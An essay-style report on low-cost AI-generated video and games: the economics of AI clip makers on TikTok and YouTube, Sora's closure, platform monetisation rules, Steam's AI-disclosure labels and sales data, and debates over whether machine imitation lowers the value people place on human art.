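The platforms earn most of their money from advertisements, which people see as long as they keep scrolling. *'Side job, self-employed, high-paid'* (Tang and Wikström, 2024) explains that this makes even very repetitive AI clips useful to a platform. A poor clip costs the platform money only if it drives viewers or advertisers away.

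Creators' income depends on views, as musicians' royalties depend on streams. Li and Banks report that in August 2026 TikTok's reward programme required creators to have 100,000 views in the previous 30 days. The Reveille quotes Jason Koebler of *404 Media* as saying that makers of AI clips are trying to "win the algorithmic lottery".

Suppose a maker posts 200 clips a month, and on average one of them catches on and earns $1,000 while the rest earn nothing. If each clip costs 50 cents to make, the maker earns an average monthly profit of $900. Someone who spent $50 filming each clip would lose $9,000 with the same results, and would need one hit in every 20 clips to break even. Cheap software therefore makes it profitable to post clips even when nearly all of them fail. The failures still use up some people's time, because a platform has to show a clip to somebody to find out whether viewers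 like it.

### How the makers work

Tang and Wikström later studied this business in more depth with Xiaoting Yu and Kylie Pappalardo. They did fieldwork in China between 2023 and 2025 and gained access to makers who usually hide their identities. *Behind "AI slop"* (2026), a summary from Australia's ADM+S research centre, reports that a typical maker could produce more than 50 videos a week. Makers look for clips that have already gone viral, work out a formula and test it before producing videos in bulk. They run several accounts on different platforms and quickly drop whatever fails to attract viewers.

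Tang and Wikström found hundreds of TikTok clips that followed one formula, "pet dance motorcycle", in which animals perform the same dance. All were animated with one AI template, and many had tens of millions of views. Tang and Wikström call the people who make such clips "operators", because they are skilled at knowing what algorithms promote.

Some makers reported earning 2,700 to 7,000 Australian dollars a month. At 50 videos a week, that is 12 to 32 dollars per video, though the highest earners may post far more than 50. A stay-at-home mother told the researchers that the work costs almost nothing and needs only a phone, so the main input is probably time.

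Xiaonan, a video maker who had lost his job at an internet company, ran six TikTok accounts with more than 100,000 followers each. He said in a live-streamed tutorial that he had made over US$5,500 from TikTok in one month. He also sells courses and charges for access to a chat group where he shares his best prompts and hashtags. Many of his students are housewives, unemployed people and college students.

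These figures probably make the business look better than it is. A man who sells courses on earning money has a reason to talk about his good months, and interviews with active creators leave out most people who tried and quit.

Some makers reuse existing footage instead of generating it. They take popular videos from Douyin, TikTok's counterpart in mainland China, replace the sound with AI narration in French, Indonesian or Swedish, and post the result on TikTok. One person may run dozens of accounts aimed at different countries, called an "account matrix". The people who filmed the original videos presumably get none of the money.

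A viral video can also bring its maker paid work. FlowingData's *Business of making AI slop videos* quotes a Washington Post report about a man in Arizona whose AI video of a kangaroo at an airport went viral. He said he then made $15,000 in commissions in three months.

### How much AI video do people see?

The most widely quoted counts come from Kapwing, a video-editing company. Its staff opened a new account on each of two platforms and classified the first 500 videos by hand. For TikTok, they also checked the featured videos under popular tags.

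| Test | Date | Videos checked | AI slop |
|---|---|---|---|
| New YouTube account, Shorts | October 2025 | 500 | 21% |
| New TikTok account | May 2026 | 500 | 59% |
| TikTok tags, children's videos | May 2026 | 2,000 | 57.4% |
| TikTok tags, all 20 categories | May 2026 | 10,742 | From 1.3% (fashion) to 57.4% (children's) |

Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* counted both videos with obviously AI-generated pictures and low-quality compilations with clearly AI-generated scripts and voices. This method misses AI video good enough to pass as real. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* adds that the classification is subjective and that Kapwing has a commercial interest in human-made content. Since Kapwing also sells AI editing tools, it's hard to know whether its interests would raise or lower the count.

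Each new-account test used a single account, and the two tests took place seven months apart, so they are a poor basis for comparing the platforms. They also measure only what the platforms show new users. TikTok gives new users broadly popular videos until it has data on what they like, so someone who has watched football there for years may see very little slop.

The share of slop varied widely between categories. Only three of the 100 videos that Kapwing checked under the tag #cartoonkids were human-made. Slop made up 35 per cent of science and education videos but less than 2 per cent of fitness, music and fashion videos. People who watch fitness or fashion videos may want to see real bodies or clothes, whereas cartoons don't need to show anything real.

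Kapwing's figures for views suggest a smaller role for AI. Its YouTube study examined the 100 top trending channels in each country, about 15,000 in all. *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026) reports that 278 of them, fewer than 2 per cent, published only AI video. Those channels had 63 billion views in total. YouTube Shorts averages 200 billion views a day, according to *From the CEO*, the January 2026 letter from YouTube's chief executive, so the 278 channels' all-time views equal less than eight hours of views on Shorts. The true total for AI video must be larger, because the count leaves out smaller channels and those that mix AI and human work.

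Kapwing estimated that the 278 channels together earn about $117 million a year. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* reports that the most successful, Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about an animated monkey, had 2.07 billion views and estimated earnings of $4.25 million a year. AI Spectrum India explains that these estimates rely on data from Social Blade, a service that tracks channels' public statistics, so they could be far from what YouTube paid.

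### What happens to human creators

Kapwing counted AI's share of the clips in a feed. AI's share of all viewing could be much lower, so the counts don't show how much human creators have lost. YouTube says it paid creators, artists and media companies over $100 billion in four years, but that total doesn't show what human creators have lost either, because it doesn't separate AI video from the rest.

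The clearest signs of lost work come from China's short dramas, serials with very brief episodes that people watch on their phones. Companies released about 128,000 of them in the first quarter of 2026, and 95 per cent were AI-generated, according to an industry association cited by Sixth Tone. Gizmodo, citing *Financial Times* reporting, describes a company that makes videos for a tenth of what they would cost with human actors and produced 8,000 minutes of them in May.

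Background actors near Hengdian World Studios, a large film studio in Zhejiang province, told the Japanese broadcaster NHK that they had lost almost all their filming work. OECD's *AI-Generated Short Dramas Cause Addiction and Job Loss in China* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports a 75 per cent drop in live-action filming. Software wrote the entry, so its figure is weaker evidence than the interviews, but both indicate a decline.

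Human productions can still become hits. Sixth Tone reports that "ENEMY", an eight-episode human-made drama, passed 800 million views. But one hit provides few jobs and does little for an extra who used to work on dozens of ordinary productions. The remaining human works may keep large audiences while most of the jobs disappear.

### Sora and Vibes

In September 2025, Meta and OpenAI each launched a feed made up entirely of AI video. Meta put Vibes inside its Meta AI app and presented it as a place to create, share and remix short clips, according to *Introducing Vibes* (Meta, 2025). OpenAI released Sora as a separate app, hoping to gain some of the attention, and perhaps the advertising money, that TikTok and Instagram get from viewers, according to *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (Michigan Public, 2026).

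Sora quickly topped Apple's American app chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam* gives monthly downloads of 3.2 million in November, 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January. Downloads often fall after a launch because the keenest people have already joined, so the number of users is better evidence. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by Kotaku, reported that Sora's daily users fell from a peak of a million to fewer than 500,000.

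OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. The app and website were to shut on 26 April and the service for outside developers on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Falling use was one of several reasons. Sora was losing about a million dollars a day, or at least $2 for each remaining daily user, so it might have closed even if its users had stayed. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to save computing power and focus on fewer products. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* also cites copyright problems and a fear inside the company that low-quality clips would damage its brand.

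People were still interested in making AI video. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) reports that in March the Chinese video generator Kling had 7.8 million monthly users and Sora had 4.7 million. If fewer than 500,000 of Sora's users opened it on a given day, the average user opened it on at most about three days a month. This estimate is rough because the numbers come from different sources, but it suggests that most people came to use Sora only occasionally, for fun. Kling doesn't depend on people returning to a feed, because its users can post their clips wherever there is already an audience.

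Vibes has lasted longer. Kata's *Meta Vibes* (2026) reports that Meta was testing it as a separate app in Mexico and Brazil by February 2026, and Magic Hour's *Meta AI Vibes* found it still running in September. At that point Meta's pages for Vibes mentioned no programme for paying creators. In Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson found Vibes compelling but soon tired of Sora. He thinks Vibes suits the large majority of people who only want to watch. The app's survival is weak evidence for that, since Meta can afford to keep a little-used app running.

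A novelty app that people open specifically for AI clips can lose half its daily users within months. TikTok mixes AI clips with human-made ones, so people see them without seeking them out.

### Rules against slop, and tools for making it

YouTube has done the most to restrict low-quality AI video. In January 2026 it closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026). Those views were about 7 per cent of the total that Kapwing had counted for AI-only channels.

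In July YouTube spelled out three kinds of content that cannot earn money, which Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) lists:

- generic or repetitive videos, such as templated stories in which characters keep meeting the same situation with the same outcome
- off-putting videos, such as a series about animals in exaggerated distress or unrelated AI clips joined together to shock people
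- AI characters who pose as human experts and give advice on health, law, money or politics

TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) explains that the new wording of YouTube's monetization policy, which took effect on 16 July, doesn't ban AI video. Tubefilter notes that the rules did not change. According to its policy page, YouTube already barred mass-produced videos, including AI content made from generic templates, from earning money. Stereogum's *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music* (2026) reports that the company went further with music in December, announcing that fully AI-generated tracks would no longer earn money.

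Refusing to pay for slop reduces the incentive to make it, but this is harder when clips cost very little to make. In the earlier example, each clip earned $5 on average and cost 50 cents. If YouTube refused to pay for half of the hits, clips would still earn $2.50 on average, and it would have to catch nine in ten to remove the profit. People upload more than 20 million videos a day, and YouTube says its reviewers can't check every one. The rule does apply to whole channels, so a maker who breaks it can lose all the income from a channel at once. Makers can limit that loss by running many accounts. Clips that earn nothing can also stay on the site and take up viewers' time.

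Stricter enforcement can also hurt human creators. Constantin describes people who make their own videos without showing their faces and say YouTube's algorithm now favours hosts on camera. YouTube has also begun asking viewers to rate AI slop on a five-point scale. Viewers can mistake human work for AI, and some creators worry that Google will use the ratings to train its own video models.

That worry arises because the platforms also supply the tools. In the same January letter in which he promised to manage AI slop, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, reported that over a million channels a day had used its AI creation tools in December. He also promised a tool that lets creators make Shorts with their own likeness. Mohan argues that YouTube shouldn't judge new formats too early, since watching other people play video games once seemed odd and is now mainstream. That's a good reason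 not to ban AI video. But every tool that makes clips cheaper to produce also makes it profitable to post more clips that fail, which YouTube then has to find.

TikTok has a similar conflict. It lets users ask for less AI content, and by November 2025 it had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated. Li and Banks report that TikTok is expanding automatic labelling with help from an industry group that sets standards for recording where media come from. TikTok also announced a $2 million fund for teaching people about AI. At the same time, it pays creators for views and offers them an assistant that writes and refines scripts (*LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*, 2026). *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) finds the same pattern across social platforms, which encourage people to use AI while trying to limit the results.

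Pinterest, where people collect pictures and videos, has added tools to filter out AI content. Meta, by contrast, treats slop the same as human-made content and uses people's reactions to determine what its algorithm shows them, according to Jagjit Chawla, a vice-president at Facebook.

### Does watching a clip mean valuing it?

Chawla's policy assumes that people's behaviour reveals what they want. This is a reasonable starting point, because viewers can swipe a clip away at any moment, so those who stay seem to prefer it to whatever might come next. Dao Insights' *Why don’t Chinese netizens care about “AI slop”?* describes viewers in China who seriously discuss the story of an AI cat video or ask how someone made it. They don't seem to feel cheated. In Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI ‘Slop’* (2026), the political scientist Emily Thorson argues that whether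 AI video matters depends on why a person is watching. Someone who wants a laugh may lose nothing if the cat isn't real, but someone who wants news is worse off if the video isn't real.

But people can watch things they would rather not see. *When 'For You' Isn't for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how TikTok's main feed responds to signals from accounts. The most effective way to stop unwanted videos was to mark them "Not Interested", an option that is hard to find in the app. Many accounts that stopped using it later had feeds dominated by the same topic again. A feed full of AI-generated cat videos may therefore mean only that the user has stopped marking them "Not Interested".

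Attention can also be involuntary. A researcher writing for the Institute of Network Cultures (2026) describes an AI-generated clip of a soldier coming home to his small daughter, which held their attention for a moment even though they recognised the formula at once. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025), a study of Sora's users, cites research in which AI tools increased engagement but lowered the content's perceived quality and authenticity. If engagement can rise while perceived quality falls, a platform that measures only engagement will mistake it for quality.

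The view that watching proves value is hardest to defend for children's videos. They had the highest share of slop on TikTok, and a two-year-old watching a video with miscounted cookies isn't comparing it with better things to do.

When an AI clip takes views from human creators, they lose income whether people enjoy the clip or merely fail to look away. A clip that people enjoy adds to the total benefit they get from video, but one that only holds their attention can leave them worse off. View counts do not distinguish between these two cases.

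Deliberate choices, such as searching for a series, following its maker or paying for it, are better evidence of value. By that standard, some AI video has willing viewers. Subscribing is a deliberate choice, and the 278 AI-only channels had 221 million subscriptions, although bots may account for some of them.

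## Video games

Buying a video game is a more deliberate choice than letting the next clip play. Players often pay before they start, and they may spend dozens of hours on a game they like. On Steam, the largest shop for PC games, developers must tell customers when a game contains AI-generated content. Even before generative AI, Steam had far more games than anyone could play, so AI can't be the only reason so many new games go unnoticed.

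### Too many games before AI

Annual game releases on Steam grew thirtyfold in the decade before most developers could use an image generator. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* counts 352 releases in 2012, 4,370 in 2016 and 10,812 in 2022, leaving out adult-only games. Steam's owner, Valve, once chose which games to sell, but in 2017 it opened the shop to anyone who paid $100, as Madanamootoo and Alla (2026) explain in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*. Software for building games had also become free or cheap.

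Some of the extra games were "asset flips". Their makers bought ready-made characters, scenery and code, joined them together with little work of their own, and sold the result. According to GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*, asset flips had already made it hard to find good games in Steam's list of new releases.

Many games released in 2024 had very few players. According to 80 Level, 43.56 per cent got fewer than ten reviews, and only 7.2 per cent got more than 500. In *Three years of AI on Steam*, the blogger fragwyz assumes about 30 sales per review, so ten reviews would mean roughly 300 copies. Developers disclosed using AI in 2,215 of that year's 18,409 games. Even if all 2,215 got fewer than ten reviews, more than a third of the games without a disclosure must have too.

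Professional developers were losing jobs as well. Madanamootoo and Alla, who have each co-founded an AI company, put layoffs at roughly 44,000 between 2022 and 2025. In an industry survey they cite, only 6 per cent of the people affected said their company had given AI as a reason, though companies may not always give their real reasons.

### What the AI label covers

Valve has required developers to disclose AI use since January 2024. The table uses figures from SteamDB, an independent database, as reported by GamesRadar+ and Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026). The last column is the difference between the previous two.

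| Period | Releases | Disclosing AI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 (12%) | 16,194 |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 (22%) | 16,493 |
| 2026, to 1 December | 29,554 | 12,311 (42%) | 17,243 |
| November 2026 alone | 5,253 | 2,790 (53%) | 2,463 |

Games with a disclosure account for about 90 per cent of the increase since 2024. As with songs on Deezer and books on Amazon, AI seems mostly to have added to what people were already releasing. It became the main source of growth only after 2024. By GaugeDB's count, about 60 per cent of that year's increase came from games with no disclosure, although *Is building games faster really better?* (2026), a post on the forum of the game engine Godot, attributes the jump to AI.

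The label is a poor measure of how much of a game was made by AI. Developers fill in the form themselves, and a game with one AI-generated texture gets the same label as a game made almost entirely of generated material. Valve also narrowed the rule in January 2026, a change noticed by the games analyst Simon Carless (Zimmer, 2026, *Steam Quietly Changed Its Generative AI Disclosure Requirements for Developers*). Developers now have to disclose AI content that players see or hear, but not AI tools they use behind the scenes. If AI writes all of a game's code and people make the art and sound, the game needs no label.

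Some of the recent growth in unlabelled games may therefore involve AI too. *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示* (松本, 2026) gives October's disclosure rate as 49.9 per cent, which leaves about 1,890 games without a label. A month later, 2,463 games had no label.

AI games' share of releases has grown faster than forecasters expected. In mid-2026, fragwyz extended the existing trend and expected AI games to pass half of all releases in 2027 or 2028, but they passed that mark in November 2026.

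In Fast Company Middle East's *Our interest in AI slop is hitting a ceiling*, Peter Woodbridge, who co-wrote a book on the creative economy, gives a much larger figure for mobile games: 186,000 titles released in six months, or about 1,000 a day. The article doesn't give a source for this number or a figure for an earlier period, so it isn't good evidence of a surge. Woodbridge doesn't know whether anyone is playing the games.

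### Do players avoid AI games?

Games with an AI label sell worse on average. fragwyz examined 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026 and counted how many reached 100 reviews, which corresponds to about 3,000 sales. Among games released in the same month, AI games reached that level about 55 per cent as often as others. The ratio had not improved in two years, although AI books on Amazon became more successful over a similar period.

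Games labelled as containing AI content increased their share of new games' sales from 3–6 per cent in 2024 to 10–27 per cent from late 2025, because there were more of them. But two hits often brought in about half or more of these games' revenue in a quarter. Large teams made successful labelled games such as *Arc Raiders* and *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6* with some AI content, so their sales don't show that players want games made mostly by AI.

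Labelled games also remain a small part of total spending. GamesRadar+ reports that they earned $660 million on Steam in 2025, about 4 per cent of the $16 billion that 80 Level reports for the whole platform.

The analytics company Game Oracle blames the label for much of the sales gap. In *AI in Games*, it examined 9,879 games released between January and October 2025, using first-month reviews as a stand-in for sales. Games with a disclosure got about 53 per cent fewer reviews. In PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*, the analyst Ross Burton says the stigma hurts developers "who otherwise would have succeeded". *The Presence of AI Negatively Affects a Game's Commercial Success* (Таран, 2026) reports that the label made almost no difference to low-quality games, while established studios sold 40 to 60 per cent less with it.

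That pattern would make sense if the label drives buyers away, since an unpopular game has few buyers to lose. But studios that use AI may also be short of money or time, and their games might have sold poorly even without the label. Comparing games by the same developer would remove much of this difference, as comparing books by the same author did on Amazon.

According to fragwyz, 22 per cent of the higher-earning AI games added their AI label after release, many around the January 2026 rule change. If the label itself puts buyers off, those games' sales should have fallen relative to sales of similar games when it appeared.

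In *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) compared reviews of AI-labelled games with reviews of games that use procedural generation, an older technique in which a program builds levels or worlds from rules that designers wrote. Reviewers recommended the procedural games 86.3 per cent of the time and the AI games 68.4 per cent. Only 4.7 per cent of reviews of AI games mentioned AI, and about half of those still recommended the game. Excluding all the reviews that mentioned AI would raise the AI games' rate by just one percentage point, so open objections to AI explain very little of the 18-point gap.

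The rest could come from worse games, or from players who dislike AI art without mentioning it. The comparison is also biased against AI games, because players apply the "procedural generation" tag themselves, which favours games that enough people have played and noticed. The gap is only 8 points among paid games but 33 points among free ones. Madanamootoo and Alla checked a smaller sample, counting each game once, and found that the typical AI-labelled game had 85.9 per cent positive reviews, about normal for Steam.

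None of this rules out a large effect on sales, because people who see the label and leave never write a review.

### What more games can't replace

Playing each of November's 5,253 new games for ten minutes would have taken 875 hours, more than the 720 hours in the month. Players already rely on friends, streamers and rankings to help them choose, so another thousand games that nobody recommends may not change what they play.

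Long games are also harder to replace than short clips or stock pictures. A player who has spent 200 hours learning a strategy game loses much of the use of that skill by switching to another. Much of an online game's value, like that of chess, comes from the other players, so a perfect copy with empty servers is almost worthless to a group of friends.

Developers can add to a game's value for years. *No Man's Sky* came out in 2016 with 18 quintillion procedurally generated planets, which players found repetitive and meaningless. They had enough planets and wanted better things to do on them. Bazzaz and Cooper describe how the game's makers recovered its reputation through years of further work. In 2025 it won an award for best ongoing game for the second time.

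These advantages mostly help games that already have an audience. A human developer releasing a first game probably faces more competition from a popular online game that people play every evening than from thousands of AI games that nobody opens.

### Where volume does harm

Games that hardly anyone plays can still delay and hide good ones. Valve's reviewers have to check every game, including low-effort AI games. GamesRadar+ cites an Alinea Analytics count in which 83 per cent of one month's new games, demos and add-ons never had more than ten people playing at once. That figure may exaggerate the failure rate, since people play add-ons inside another game, but it supports the site's view that low-effort AI games take little attention or revenue directly.

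Valve aims to review a game within three to five business days, but *Valve cancels February’s Steam Next Fest as game reviews take 12 days* (Popa, 2026) reports that reviews were taking up to twelve by late 2026. October's Next Fest, a showcase for unreleased games, had 7,240 demos, 65 per cent more than June's. *Steam users dealt huge blow* (GAMINGbible, 2026) reports that developers complained that low-effort games were burying theirs. Valve then cancelled the February 2027 event, so developers who had planned a release around it lost a chance to find players.

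Valve attributes the problem to the number of submissions and doesn't mention AI in its announcement. The company is hiring reviewers, and developers must now run a game through Steam for at least five minutes before submitting it, because some submitted builds have never been played that way. Valve also plans to improve personal recommendations and include some randomness to give new games a chance. Randomness helps unknown human developers only if a reasonable share of the randomly chosen games are worth trying.

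Cheap, simple games are more exposed to competition from machine-generated ones. Bazzaz and Cooper found that paid AI-labelled games cost $10.23 on average, against $11.41 across Steam, and that 28.7 per cent were casual games, against 12.7 per cent overall. Someone who wants a puzzle for one evening will accept a substitute more readily than someone whose friends all play the same game.

A small game built on one clever idea is easy to clone because its demo reveals the idea. Copyright generally protects a game's art and code but not its rules. If AI cuts the time needed to copy a game from months to days, a clone could go on sale while the original is still waiting for review.

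### From pictures to playable worlds

AI can now produce most of the separate parts of a game, including art, music, voices, dialogue, translations and working code. Developers mainly disclose using it for pictures. We Love It's *AI Disclosures* sorted the disclosures of 18,364 released games, many of which mention several uses:

| Use | Share of AI-labelled games |
|---|---|
| 2D images | 65.6% |
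| Marketing material | 28.9% |
| Music | 17.2% |
| Translation | 17.0% |
| Code | 13.9% |
| Voices | 9.7% |
| Content generated during play | 2.2% |
| Levels or worlds | 0.8% |

The figure for code is probably far too low, because developers no longer have to report coding tools. Successful games use AI differently from failures. fragwyz found that 24 per cent of AI games with at least 1,000 reviews disclosed AI voices, compared with 8 per cent of those that failed, while AI pictures were more common among the failures. This doesn't show that AI voices made the games succeed, because larger studios have more voices to record and more languages to cover.

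Players are often more accepting of AI when it does something a human author couldn't do at the same scale. Bazzaz and Cooper quote reviewers who enjoyed talking freely with AI characters, including an arrogant king who mocks the player's storytelling.

Some systems go further and generate the world itself. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turned a written description into a place that a person could explore for a few minutes. Such a place still needs goals, rules and a reason to return before it can compete with a game that people play for weeks. Only 149 of the games that We Love It sorted disclosed any AI-generated levels or worlds. The revenue of AI-labelled games therefore comes overwhelmingly from conventional games with some AI content. It is weak evidence that people will pay for a wholly generated game.

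### Suspicion of human-made games

Developers complain that people now call games "AI slop" without evidence, as Foley (2026) reports in *"AI slop" has become a harmful insult hurled around with no evidence*. The accusation can cost a human developer sales even if no AI game competes with hers.

In an earlier experiment by Bazzaz and Cooper, people played short levels of *Super Mario Bros.* and the puzzle game *Sokoban* without knowing who or what had made them. Their guesses were barely better than chance, but they rated levels they believed to be AI-made as less fun and more frustrating than identical levels they believed to be human-made. A person who designs a level by hand can therefore get a lower rating because a player mistakes it for AI work.

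Some Steam reviewers who noticed several AI-generated pictures in a game also began to doubt its music and writing, including parts that people may have made. This is a form of Akerlof's lemons problem.

No one knows how often players falsely accuse human developers of using AI. Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, searched negative reviews for words linked to criticism of AI. Such words appeared in 24 per cent of negative reviews of games labelled as containing AI content and in 14 per cent of negative reviews of unlabelled games. The 14 per cent doesn't measure false accusations, because the search included words such as "lazy", which players used about bad games long before AI, and because some unlabelled games do contain AI content.

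### The case for telling players

Tim Sweeney, whose company Epic Games runs a store that competes with Steam, thinks Steam's AI disclosure labels make no sense because nearly all future games will involve AI. The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026) reports that he also calls the requirement harmful to developers, while the composer Joris de Man and the developer Mike Bithell say players should know when a game uses AI.

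Players have several reasons for wanting to know whether a game uses generative AI. One commenter quoted in Digital Watch's *Generative AI now powers 20% of new Steam games* asked, "What am I paying for if it's all AI?" Others object to studios replacing artists, or to AI companies training models on artists' work without permission. Some of these players enjoy a game and still refuse to recommend it. They care about how the game was made, which they can't learn by playing it for an hour and asking for a refund.

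Labels can also save players time. Buckley, in *Reddit users call for a way to hide Steam games*, describes players who want to filter AI games out of the shop. A filter could make human-made games easier to find, but with the present label it would hide games with a single AI-generated texture as well as those made almost entirely by AI. Bazzaz and Cooper want developers to state which parts AI made, how people checked them and why the studio used AI.

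Without reliable labels, players investigate for themselves. Members of the Steam group AI Check 2 look for undisclosed AI content and mark games that hide it as "Not Recommended". Bazzaz and Cooper cite thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people who admitted using AI lost some trust, but those exposed by others lost more. Developers who used AI can therefore limit the loss of trust by admitting it early, while those who didn't may have to publish sketches and working files to convince players who have already decided that they did.

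## Whether audiences value human work less once machines imitate it

In March 2025 OpenAI released an image generator that could redraw a photograph in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio of the director Hayao Miyazaki. A post suggesting it as a filter for family photos drew 20 million views, and people were soon turning memes, portraits and snapshots of their children into Ghibli scenes. The studio's films did not change, and presumably few of the people who made these pictures would otherwise have paid an artist for one. If the pictures harmed the films, they did so by changing how people feel when watching them.

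### Hoel's semantic apocalypse

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, thinks audiences have started to value human work less now that machines imitate it. In *Welcome to the semantic apocalypse*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he describes turning a photo of his children into a Ghibli-style picture and exclaiming in delight. By the third picture it was less fun, and he began to feel sad.

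Hoel argues that enough "close-enough creations" will make the originals feel less meaningful, even if the imitations are not as good. A Ghibli artist spent 15 months on a single scene, and Hoel generated a rough equivalent in 30 seconds. His version lacked the complexity of the original because all the action moved in the same direction.

Hoel compares the effect of mass imitation on art to semantic satiation, in which a word repeated many times starts to sound like noise. Nobody is sure why this happens. Neurons respond less strongly to a repeated stimulus, so the word may stop setting off its usual associations. Attention may also shift from the word's meaning to its sound. Hoel expects that mass imitation will similarly leave people noticing only the surface of a style.

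Hoel's evidence is thin. It consists of his own reaction, a post by someone who felt the same way, and his impression that many others do. His main example is a prediction about *My Neighbor Totoro*, a Ghibli film his son chooses to watch every weekend. Hoel expected to feel more distant from it the next time because it would "just be more Ghibli", but he published this before watching the film again.

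Hoel also explains that he loves *Totoro* because an adult can sense the threat of death behind the children's adventures, though nobody in the film dies. A filter that gives a family photo soft colours and big eyes doesn't reproduce that sense of threat, so it isn't obvious why even a million such photos should weaken it.

### Ultramarine, Caruso and the camera

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that technology has been making art less special for centuries. Medieval painters made their best blue, ultramarine, from a stone mined in the mountains of Afghanistan. Transporting the stone and extracting the pigment made ultramarine so expensive that painters kept it mainly for the Virgin Mary's coat, and a peasant might see that blue only in church. In the 19th century, the chemist Christian Gmelin discovered how to make it artificially. By the 1960s, the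 French artist Yves Klein could cover whole canvases with a synthetic blue, and Alexander suspects that he himself would frown at one and walk past.

Recordings had a similar effect on singing. Hearing the tenor Enrico Caruso in Italy might once have been the highlight of a person's life, but the phonograph let people hear him twenty times a day at home. Photography destroyed much of the trade in realistic portraits and city views, and Alexander says the painters retreated into Impressionism and Cubism.

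Alexander accepts that he lost "something deep and beautiful" when these changes took away his ability to marvel at a live Caruso performance, though he can't wish that nobody had invented the phonograph. He considers two consolations and finds neither fully convincing. The first is that people have more music, but this may not make up for feeling less about each piece, just as a thousand pleasant one-night stands don't equal one great love affair. The second is that new art forms may grow out of old ones that have become commonplace, as anime depended on cheap colour and mass-produced images. But if AI becomes better than every human artist, it could make each new form commonplace as well.

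Alexander ends with advice for individuals. Drawing on the writer G. K. Chesterton, he says that a person who really pays attention can find the thousandth sunset as beautiful as the first. Anyone can still put on a Mozart symphony and listen. He admits that this doesn't solve the problem for society, because some people won't manage to pay that kind of attention.

Some of his examples are closer to the Ghibli pictures than others. Caruso's recordings captured his own singing and made him richer and more famous, while a Ghibli-style family photo contains nothing that Miyazaki drew and earns him nothing. Synthetic ultramarine is a better parallel, because it reproduced the look of the old pigment without the long journey the pigment had required. But the synthetic version mainly made the blue less rare, and *Totoro* had stopped being rare long before 2025. Hoel still loved the film even though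 his children could watch it every weekend.

### Tiring of a word and tiring of a style

Semantic satiation, in which a repeated word seems to lose its meaning, usually wears off within minutes, often as soon as somebody uses the word in a sentence. If a style recovered as easily, *Totoro* would regain its effect after a viewer spent a few days away from the internet. Satiation also depends on repeating one word in quick succession, whereas people who scroll past Ghibli-style pictures see different faces and rooms, with other posts in between.

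Seeing a picture repeatedly can even make people like it more. In 2003 the psychologist James Cutting reported that students came to prefer lesser-known Impressionist paintings that he had briefly shown them several times. Aaron Meskin and colleagues suspected that this worked only because the paintings were good. They ran a similar experiment with pictures by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages, and students liked those less after seeing them more often. Repetition may help people notice what is good or bad about a picture. If so, seeing many poor imitations would make people tire of the imitations, whereas Hoel expects them to tire of the original too.

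Hold music may be a better comparison than a repeated word. After years of hearing a tune while on hold, people associate it with waiting, and a week without phone calls won't change that. A style that people have seen in thousands of jokes and advertisements could similarly remind them of those jokes and advertisements. Because the damage would come from memory, it could last for years. It might be worst for people who see the imitations first. Someone who first watches *Totoro* after years of Ghibli filters may never find its look fresh.

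### Does seeing machine art change how people see human art?

One reader of Hoel's essay was more hopeful and compared AI art to fast food. As the reader tells it, American fast food spread across Europe and seemed to be taking over, but people who had grown up with it then began to rediscover traditional cooking. Machine-made pictures might similarly make people appreciate human ones more.

There is some early experimental evidence that people rate human art more highly when they compare it with AI art. Horton, White and Iyengar of Columbia University published six experiments in 2023, with 2,965 participants. In three of them, people rated two paintings one after the other. The researchers assigned the labels regardless of who had made the paintings, so the same painting could be labelled as human work for one person and AI work for another. People rated a second painting labelled as human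 work more highly when the first was labelled as AI work than when both were labelled as human. In the last of the three, with 709 people chosen to represent the American population, this raised the second painting's creativity rating by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, judging by the reported test statistic.

This is the opposite of what Hoel fears, but participants saw only one AI-labelled picture, and it wasn't an imitation of the one they saw next. The benefit also seems to depend on an explicit comparison. According to Columbia Business School, people who judged an unlabelled work without any mention of AI did not value it more highly. Horton therefore suggests that artists remind buyers how much of the art on Etsy, an online craft marketplace, comes from algorithms.

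In *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) tested whether AI art changes people's attitudes to artists. They randomly assigned 470 Americans to see an AI-generated picture labelled as such, the same picture credited to an invented human artist, or no picture. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "A person who wants to become an artist should go for it" on a seven-point scale. Average support for careers in the arts was 5.63 in the AI-label group, 5.89 in the human-label group and 5.47 in the group that saw no picture.

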